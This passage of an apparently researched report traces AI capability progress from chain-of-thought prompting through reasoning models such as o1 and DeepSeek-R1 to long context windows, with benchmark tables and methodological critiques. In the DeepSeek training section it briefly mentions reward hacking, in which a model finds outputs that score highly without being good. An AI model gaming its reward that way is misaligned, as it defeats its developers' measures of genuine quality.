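| GSM8K | PaLM, 540 billion | Worked examples with steps | 17.9 | 56.9 | Wei and colleagues |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, instruction-trained | "Let's think step by step" | 10.4 | 40.7 | Kojima and colleagues |
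| GSM8K | PaLM, 540 billion, with steps | Majority voting | 56.5 | 74.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| MATH | PaLM, 540 billion | Training on technical text (Minerva) | 8.8 | 33.6 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| MATH | Minerva, 540 billion | Majority voting | 33.6 | 50.3 | Lewkowycz and colleagues |
| MATH | Model based on GPT-4 | Step-level scorer instead of voting | 69.6 | 78.2 | Lightman and colleagues |

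The three PaLM rows show why it is hard to divide the credit between model size and reasoning steps. Going from 8 to 540 billion weights without steps added 13 points. Adding steps to the smallest model lowered its score by 0.8 points. Doing both added 52 points, about 40 more than the sum of the two separate effects. Majority voting also helped larger models more, adding 3.2 points on GSM8K for a 20-billion-weight model and 17.9 for the 540-billion-weight PaLM.

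An experimenter with only the 8-billion-weight model would have concluded that writing out steps was useless. Wei and colleagues called the technique an emergent ability of scale, but they tested only three sizes of PaLM and marked each answer simply right or wrong, so the threshold may be less sharp than it looks. Their error analysis suggests gradual improvement. They sorted 45 mistakes made by the middle-sized PaLM into 20 misunderstandings of the question, 18 missing steps and 7 other mistakes, and the largest model corrected a substantial share of each kind.

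Size also mattered less once developers had better training data. *TinyGSM* (2023) started with a model of 1.3 billion weights that scored 44.6 per cent on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on synthetic problems with solutions written in Python raised its score to 68.2 per cent, and adding a verifier raised the system's score to 81.5 per cent. The model was more than seven million times smaller than the one Cobbe and colleagues had projected would be needed to reach 80 per cent. However, GPT-3.5 had written all the synthetic problems and solutions, so the small model benefited from what a much larger one had learned.

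By then GSM8K left models little room to improve. OpenAI reported 92 per cent for GPT-4 in March 2023, although it had included part of the GSM8K training set in the model's training data. On MATH, it reported 76.6 per cent for GPT-4o in May 2024. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported scores for a few people, including about 40 per cent for a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics and 90 per cent for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A general product had therefore passed the student's score and was approaching the medallist's before the first reasoning model came out. These comparisons are rough because so few people were tested, and they reveal little about performance on longer problems.

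### The planning failures

Critics looked for the limits of this progress in planning, where a model has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University used problems that ordinary planning software solves easily, such as Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they found that GPT-4 produced a correct plan for only about a third of the Blocksworld problems. Its average success rate across the kinds of planning problem they tested was about 12 per cent.

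They also disguised Blocksworld by replacing the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, without changing the rules. GPT-4 then solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner, because it uses only the rules. The critics concluded that the model was drawing on familiar text about stacking blocks rather than working out the consequences of each move.

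All-or-nothing scoring explains some of the poor results, but it cannot easily explain why the model did worse on the disguised version, because both versions need the same number of moves. The drop shows that the model's reasoning depended heavily on familiar wording. It does not show that the model did no reasoning at all, since people would probably find the disguised version harder too.

Chain of thought did not solve the problem. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati gave models worked examples of stacking problems. The examples helped a lot only when they closely matched the problem, and the benefit faded quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. Wei and colleagues, who invented the technique, had already found the same weakness when they gave PaLM worked examples of joining the last letters of two words. Extra words would make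 the task hardly any harder for a person who understood the procedure, but PaLM's accuracy fell from 99 per cent with two words to 94.8 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four.

The wording of the examples could matter just as much. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that got the model to do it perfectly. The model could do the task, but users had no reliable way to find a prompt that worked.

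Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan by themselves but can suggest plans for other software to check. In the team's earlier tests, GPT-4 did much better on ordinary Blocksworld when a program reported its errors and it could try again, though it still failed most problems in the disguised version. Asking models to think longer helped less. According to an Epoch AI essay on reasoning models, models such as the original GPT-4 gained sharply less from prompting as their chains of thought grew longer.

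## Were the reasoning models of 2024 a breakthrough?

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT the same day. Unlike GPT-4, o1 kept improving as its chains of thought grew longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one was failing. It describes the training only in outline. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and published the training method.

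### How checking answers produces long reasoning

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights, meaning it had learned only to predict the next token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions to imitate, to turn it into an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The training used questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with the reasoning in a marked section and the final answer after it. An attempt earned one reward if the answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and another for following this format. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge because, over a long training run, the model tends to find outputs that get high scores without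 being good, a problem called reward hacking.

The training program then compares the attempts at each question with one another. An attempt that earns reward *r* has an advantage of

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0, leaving the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. It limits how far one update can change the probabilities, and it penalises drift from a recent copy of the model. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing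 about how to solve the problem.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a hard exam for strong American high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent with majority voting over 16 attempts. Both later scores are well above the average for human competitors.

The average response grew steadily during training until the model was writing hundreds or thousands of tokens per question, even though DeepSeek did not reward length. An attempt that checks a result, or goes back and tries another method, is more likely to reach the right answer, so each update makes that behaviour more common. Two changes looked sudden. At one point the model began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step. At step 8,200, accuracy and response length both jumped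 because DeepSeek had just doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make the public model, R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then added further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, only slightly more than R1-Zero. It improved mostly at following instructions and giving answers people prefer.

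The description "reinforcement learning alone" leaves out that R1-Zero's base model had already been trained on a good deal of step-by-step reasoning, because the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

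### OpenAI's lead, and how long it lasted

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which did not have this training. The figures are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in one attempt. For Codeforces, a programming contest site, they are instead the percentage of human competitors the model outperformed.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
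| Codeforces (percentile) | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |

The gains were largest in competition mathematics and programming, and small in general knowledge. Some of the baseline scores are uncertain. OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's score on the AIME as 12 per cent in the text and 9.3 per cent in the table. The table also gives GPT-4o 60.3 per cent on MATH, well below the 76.6 per cent that OpenAI had reported in May. Measured from the higher figure, o1's gain on that test is 18 points instead of 34.

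OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions in GPQA Diamond, and o1 was the first model to beat them. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

The first product was much weaker than the model in OpenAI's headline figures. Users got o1-preview, which scored 44.6 per cent on the AIME, in September, and the full o1 only in December. This fits Patel's expectation that companies release an ability before it works well. OpenAI's charts also show AIME accuracy rising smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more computing during the answer, with no point at which the model suddenly began to reason. Each further gain required multiplying the amount of training or computing.

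Other companies caught up quickly. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It ranks above the two models OpenAI had released four months earlier, o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6), but below the full o1 (142.7). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within the margin of error of o1 in February 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March. DeepSeek's paper made the method public, but DeepSeek first had to work out its own version, so secrecy did not protect OpenAI's lead for long.

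### The size of the jump

The same index gives an estimate of how far o1 stood above the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best earlier model, scored 130.0 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6 twelve weeks later. According to Epoch AI, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point gain equals 1.1 years of progress. Subtracting the twelve weeks leaves a discontinuity of a little over ten months, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

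Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini is wide, running from 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump could represent anything from three to thirteen months of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 130 to anchor the scale. Comparing the fitted trend lines instead of single models gives a gap of 4.7 points on the day o1-mini came out, or about nine months of progress.

o1-mini was also not clearly outside the old trend. Epoch's method, applied to the non-reasoning models, predicts a score between about 127 and 138 for the next record-setter in September 2024, and o1-mini's score is in that range. The jump was therefore neither substantial nor robust by AI Impacts' standards. Because the score is an average, one ability could still have jumped more, most likely competition mathematics. Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models had been improving slowly on a practice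 version of the AIME and that reasoning models scored far higher.

### A faster trend, with an uncertain start

The pace of progress after o1 is better evidence for a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. However, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the data do not rule out a speed-up without a break.

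In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores on its own index were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 on the earlier trend. By June 2026, the trend line for reasoning models was about 18 points above where the earlier trend would have been. Fewer than 5 of those points came from the initial gap, and the other 13 or so came from the faster rate. If the earlier trend is a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise, reasoning models brought a small initial jump and a large increase in the rate of progress.

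The rate of 6 points a year may not be a fair guide, because it averages a flat period with a fast one. In Epoch's table, the record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. So progress also sped up among models that Epoch classes as non-reasoning, and it did so before o1. At 11 points a year, o1-mini's lead is worth between four and five months of progress, and GPT-4.5 did overtake it after five and a half months. The flat period is uncertain, since GPT-4's score could be about 4 points higher or 5 lower. Some of the later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from reasoning models. Epoch AI notes, for instance, that DeepSeek-V3 was trained partly on the output of an early version of R1.

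An older analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, also puts the speed-up before o1. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines, and the best fit had the bend at 8 April 2024. The 90 per cent interval for that date ends on 19 August, a few weeks before o1-preview came out. On its face, this rules out o1 as the cause.

But two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump. If progress did jump in September 2024 and then continued at a steeper rate, the best-fitting bend would come earlier than the jump. The two lines from Epoch's September 2026 analysis show the size of this effect, since they cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards. An April bend is therefore compatible with either a break in September or a speed-up that began in the spring. METR's time horizons do not settle which occurred, because one fit to the data puts the acceleration in February or March 2024,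 while Epoch AI puts it in October.

Even an exact date would leave the cause unclear, because developers made three changes within a few months. They began using more reinforcement learning, using more computing power for each answer, and having models write long chains of thought. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes.

### What the training was worth, and where it did not help

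In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1, and divided that by its estimate of GPT-4o's training compute. The gain was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, within a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably used less than 20 per cent as much compute as the original training.

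A tenfold gain equals about 20 months of scaling if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite. The range is from zero to more than three years. The estimate depends on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and it does not account for other improvements made in the same period.

Epoch compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and found that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally to this gain. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which adds to the cost of every answer, while the developer pays for the training only once.

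Scores on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch's comparison showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Those without improvement included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. OpenAI's raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. When ARC Prize ran o1 on its ARC-AGI test in 2024, the scores were modest compared with the model's gains on other tests.

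The fourth measure in Epoch's April 2026 study, an index built from the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions, which could explain the result. But Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration reliably.

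The tasks that improved most have answers that are easy to check, as expected from how the models are trained. Benchmarks are also weighted towards these tasks, so the true share of useful work that did not improve may be larger than a tenth.

### New ability, or an old one made reliable?

Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, because a question on which every attempt fails provides no success to reinforce. It may therefore add no new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing trained models with the models they started from, mainly on pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

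The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of problems from the Minerva paper, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

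Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time will almost certainly solve both if it gets 256 attempts at each. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, its average accuracy climbs from 2 to 45 per cent, but it will never solve the second problem, however many attempts it gets.

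Yue and colleagues found further signs that the trained models were relying on what the base model could already do. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it might well have written them itself. To check whether the base model was just guessing, they read its solutions to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved. For 24 of those problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. By contrast, distillation, which here means training a small model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised the number of problems solved at every number of attempts. This suggests that the small model had learned something new.

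*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that pass@*k* overstates how well base models reason, because a model given enough attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In its tests, which counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained models did better than the base models at every number of attempts.

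Evidence from larger models is mixed. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, using the same number of tokens for both models in each pair. On MATH problems the non-thinking models caught up, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The thinking models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was wider on the 2025 AIME. Either thinking helps more on harder problems, or the older exam had leaked into the training data. Human contestants found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, which suggests leakage.

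The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that reinforcement learning makes a base model succeed more often on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems close to the limit of its ability. A later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), claims to extend models' abilities beyond those of their base models by controlling the order of the training problems.

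For the models Yue and colleagues tested, the case that training mostly draws out existing ability is fairly strong. But none of their base models had more than 32 billion weights, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. Pass@*k* is also a poor measure of what people can use, because someone who asks a question once gets one answer, and a correct solution among 128 is little help without a way to find it. If ability built up gradually in base models and a method then made it dependable within a year, it would look from outside as if reasoning had arrived suddenly.

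### Did the models only appear to reason?

The Apple study mainly tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move.

Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero. Near the difficulty where they failed completely, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned general problem-solving methods.

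A score of zero on a long puzzle is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model's score can collapse as puzzles get longer even if its accuracy per move stays the same. A model that makes 99.9 per cent of its moves correctly and never repairs a mistake would finish a seven-disc puzzle (127 moves) 88 per cent of the time, a ten-disc puzzle (1,023 moves) 36 per cent of the time and a twelve-disc puzzle (4,095 moves) about 2 per cent of the time. Long solutions may also exceed the models' token limit. If each move takes ten tokens to write, a thirteen-disc solution needs about 82,000 tokens, and the models had at most 64,000.

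*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose co-author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, raises this second objection. It proposes that the models can partly detect how much they are able to write, which might explain why they gave up early. It also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that with a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Apple had tested the models on larger groups with that boat and marked them as failing when they didn't solve the puzzle.

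These objections invalidate the River Crossing results above five pairs and weaken the argument based on long solutions, but they don't show that the models reason in a general way. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that models did no better when given an explicit algorithm to follow, which is hard to explain if their only difficulty was finding a method. Still, the reasoning models failed at a higher level of difficulty than the ordinary ones did, so the training extended the range of these puzzles they could solve.

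### Where reasoning stands in 2026

Reasoning training soon became standard. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. The highest score on the index rose roughly linearly from September 2024 to June 2026, by which time Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, about 26 points above o1-mini. Small models improved too. Google's Gemma 4, a 31-billion-weight model released in April 2026, scores about the same as the full o1.

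The most persistent weakness is in tasks with no reliable automatic check. DeepSeek could not write a rule for identifying good prose, and using a neural network as the judge risked reward hacking, so it relied on human-labelled data and kept the reinforcement learning short. Slow checks are a lesser obstacle. R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering because each test took so long to run, but DeepSeek expected to fix that in later versions. Researchers have begun to extend the training to answers that are harder to check. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's 2025 work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which developed general techniques for such tasks.

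How far this has succeeded is hard to measure. The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautioned in April 2026 that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. Few benchmarks in other fields cover enough generations of models to show whether it did.

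## Did longer context windows bring usable long context?

A reasoning model's chain of thought has to fit in the context window along with the question. By the end of its training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, 32 times the size of GPT-3's context window. Reasoning models therefore depended on long context, another capability that earlier models lacked. It had arrived, at least nominally, a few months before o1.

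### From 2,048 tokens to a million

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists the context windows of OpenAI's models, which doubled three times between 2018 and 2022. He predicted a doubling about every two years when the longest GPT-4 window had reached 128,000 tokens. Google's longest window passed a million tokens within months. Epoch AI later estimated that the longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 10-fold to 50-fold. The table combines Rickard's and Epoch AI's figures with later ones from the developers.

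| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, or 32,768 in a larger version |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
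| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1 million |

Context windows grew from 4,096 tokens to about a million, or eight doublings, in about two years. At the 2018 to 2022 pace, that would have taken nearly eleven years. But the growth came in several steps, and no step in the table equals more than about four years of progress at the old pace. By AI Impacts' standard, this was a sharp change in the growth rate, with no single jump equal to ten years of progress.

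Other companies took longer to reach a million tokens. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI offered developers a million tokens with GPT-4.1, went back to 256,000 with GPT-5.2, and returned to a million with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Anthropic's largest models reached a million in February 2026, although ITPro points out that the smaller Claude Sonnet models already had similar windows. Advertised lengths have since levelled off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a million tokens for that model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models take 1.05 million, about half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two years earlier.

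### Why length looked like a hard barrier

A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a token's query with the key of every earlier token to score how relevant each earlier one is, then averages their values, weighted by the scores. This process, called attention, happens many times in parallel in every layer, and each parallel copy is called a head.

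With full attention, a text of *n* tokens requires about *n*²/2 comparisons per head. A text of 2,048 tokens needs 2.1 million, and one 512 times as long (1,048,576 tokens) needs 550 billion, about 262,000 times as many. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives this quadratic growth as the reason developers often trained transformers with windows of only 512 to 2,048 tokens.

The ratio makes the barrier look worse than it was, because attention is a small part of the computation at short lengths. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation for each token however long the text is. In a network of width *d*, that is roughly 24*d*² operations per token in each layer, while attention's comparisons and averaging take about 2*nd* for a text of *n* tokens. Attention therefore takes about *n*/(12*d*) times as much computation as everything else. GPT-3 has a width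 of 12,288, so in a full-attention model of the same shape, attention would take 1.4 per cent as much computation as everything else at 2,048 tokens, and about seven times as much at a million. The total computation per token would rise about eightfold. That is a large increase but a feasible one, and developers had other obstacles to overcome first.

### What each technique removed

One obstacle to longer context windows was how models represented word order. Attention alone ignores order, so early models learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the window, and a model trained on 2,048 positions had none for the 2,049th. Rotary position embeddings, published by Su and colleagues in 2021, instead rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The positions of a query at *m* and a key at *n* then affect their attention score only through the angle (*m* −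 *n*)*θ*, which depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Models with rotary positions still failed on texts much longer than those in training, because the later positions produced angles that were new to the model. In 2023, several groups found they could scale the new positions down to fit the old range. To extend a window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the developer divides every position by eight, so that token 16,000 gets the angle that token 2,000 used to have. A short round of further training lets the model adjust to the finer spacing. The open model LongChat-13B reached 16,384 tokens this way.

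Memory was another obstacle. A straightforward program stores the whole table of scores before using it. At a million tokens and two bytes per score, a full square table takes 2.2 terabytes for a single head. FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022) processes the table in small blocks, using the chip's fastest memory, and keeps only running totals. It performs the same comparisons and gives the same answer, but its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the input instead of the square of the length.

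A model also has to store the key and value of every earlier token while it writes, or it would have to recompute them for each new one. The size of this store per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 covers keys and values. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and 64 query heads, with 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. If every query head had its own keys and values, each token would take 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 megabytes. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set. Llama 3.1 70B has only 8 sets for its 64 query heads, which cuts the store to 327,680 bytes per token.

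| Text length (tokens) | Without sharing | With grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.4 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 131,072 (the model's window) | 344 GB | 43 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 2,749 GB | 344 GB |

Llama 3.1 70B's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. If its attention heads didn't share keys and values, storing them for one user with a full context window would take more than twice as much memory as the weights. DeepSeek's latent attention reduces memory use further by storing one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model reconstructs the keys and values for all the heads. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and stores 576 numbers per token in each, so it needs about 70 kilobytes per token, a fifth as much as Llama 3.1 70B, although it has nearly ten times as many weights.

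Processing a very long text takes more memory than a single chip has. Ring Attention, which researchers at Berkeley published in 2023, splits the text among several chips and passes the attention keys and values around them in a ring. Each chip computes on one batch while it receives the next. Adding chips lets the system handle longer texts, though it doesn't reduce the total computation.

Sparse and hybrid designs reduce the computation. In sliding-window attention, a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, and in sparse attention it attends to a selection from the whole text. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size summary. Epoch AI reports that the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three linear layers for every full-attention layer, which cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter.

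These techniques let a model accept a long text, but it also has to learn to use one, and most web pages are short. Developers therefore train mainly on short texts and finish with longer ones. MPT-30B, for instance, was trained on a trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2025) reviews studies that found a small amount of training on long texts greatly improves retrieval from long inputs, provided that developers add long books and code repositories without distorting the mix of subjects. Some researchers also write artificial questions whose answers lie at random places in a long text.

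### Who still pays the quadratic cost

Companies rarely publish the designs of their best models, but Epoch AI tested for full attention from outside. It sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, asked for a one-word reply, and timed the wait for the first word. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt of 100,000 lengthened the wait by 0.14 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by Epoch's fitted curve the same addition at a million tokens lengthens it by 0.32 seconds. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Epoch infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models.

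The fitted curve for Sol implies a wait of about 18 seconds at 850,000 tokens, including 7.5 seconds from the quadratic part. So at least one leading developer reached a million tokens even though the quadratic part still added substantially to the wait. Prices reflect some of the extra computation. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and its programming tool Codex condenses older material by default before reaching that length. TechInformed reported a similar surcharge above 200,000 tokens when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic dropped it a month later, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*.

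### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) was the first careful test of whether models used their context windows. Liu and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answered it and 9, 19 or 29 passages on related subjects that did not. They varied the position of the answering passage, which should make no difference if a model uses its whole input equally well.

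Models did best when the answer was in the first or last passage and worst when it was in the middle, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 88.3 per cent of the questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1 per cent from memory when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it did worse than with none. Each passage was at most 100 tokens, so this failure occurred at a few thousand tokens. Versions of the same models with longer context windows did no better on inputs that fitted in both windows.

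Liu and colleagues also ran a test without natural language, giving models lists of up to 300 pairs of random codes and asking for the partner of one code. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect, but several other models again did poorly when the pair was in the middle of the list. Stating the question before the list as well as after it nearly solved this task. A model of this kind processes each part of its input using only what came before, so a question that appears only at the end can't affect how it processes the list. Repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

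### Harder tests, shorter lengths

Developers often advertised long windows with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one known sentence in a long unrelated text. Chroma's *Context Rot* notes that models score almost perfectly on this test, but that it measures only simple retrieval. Chroma sells databases for retrieving text, so it benefits if long windows work badly, but independent tests support its conclusion.

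Hsieh and colleagues at Nvidia published RULER in 2024. It added tasks with several needles, chains of variables to trace (if X1 is 7 and X2 equals X1, which variables are 7?), and counts of the most common words in a text. The researchers set a pass mark of 85.6 per cent, the score the small model Llama 2 7B achieved on 4,000 tokens. All 17 models they tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half passed at that length. danjcleary reviewed RULER and two other sets of tests in *Do long context windows actually work?* and found that most models begin to get worse between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

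A model can pass many retrieval tests by matching words in the question to words in the text. NoLiMa (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes that shortcut. The hidden sentence might be that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half as high as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, which was among the best, dropped from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent.

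Epoch AI measured usable context as a length that can be compared with the advertised one. It used Fiction.liveBench, a test of how well models follow a story, and MRCR, in which a model has to pick out one of several similar passages from a long conversation. For each model, Epoch fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and took the length where the line crossed 80 per cent as the usable context.

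| Model | Date | Advertised window | Length at 80 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,855 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 876,930 |

The model with the longest window had one of the shortest usable lengths. Epoch estimated that usable length grew over 250-fold in nine months, though the records in the table grew about 128-fold. The highest figure is uncertain because Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens and Epoch had to extrapolate. The March, April and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 123,000, 14,000 and 26,000 tokens, and it is hard to believe that the model's real ability changed that much.

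Reasoning training probably accounts for part of the rise. In Epoch's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaches 2,341 tokens in its ordinary form and 11,250 in a variant that apparently had 8,000 tokens for thinking. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show similar gaps. A model that can write down what it finds can search in stages, so progress on one missing capability, reasoning, may have improved another, long context.

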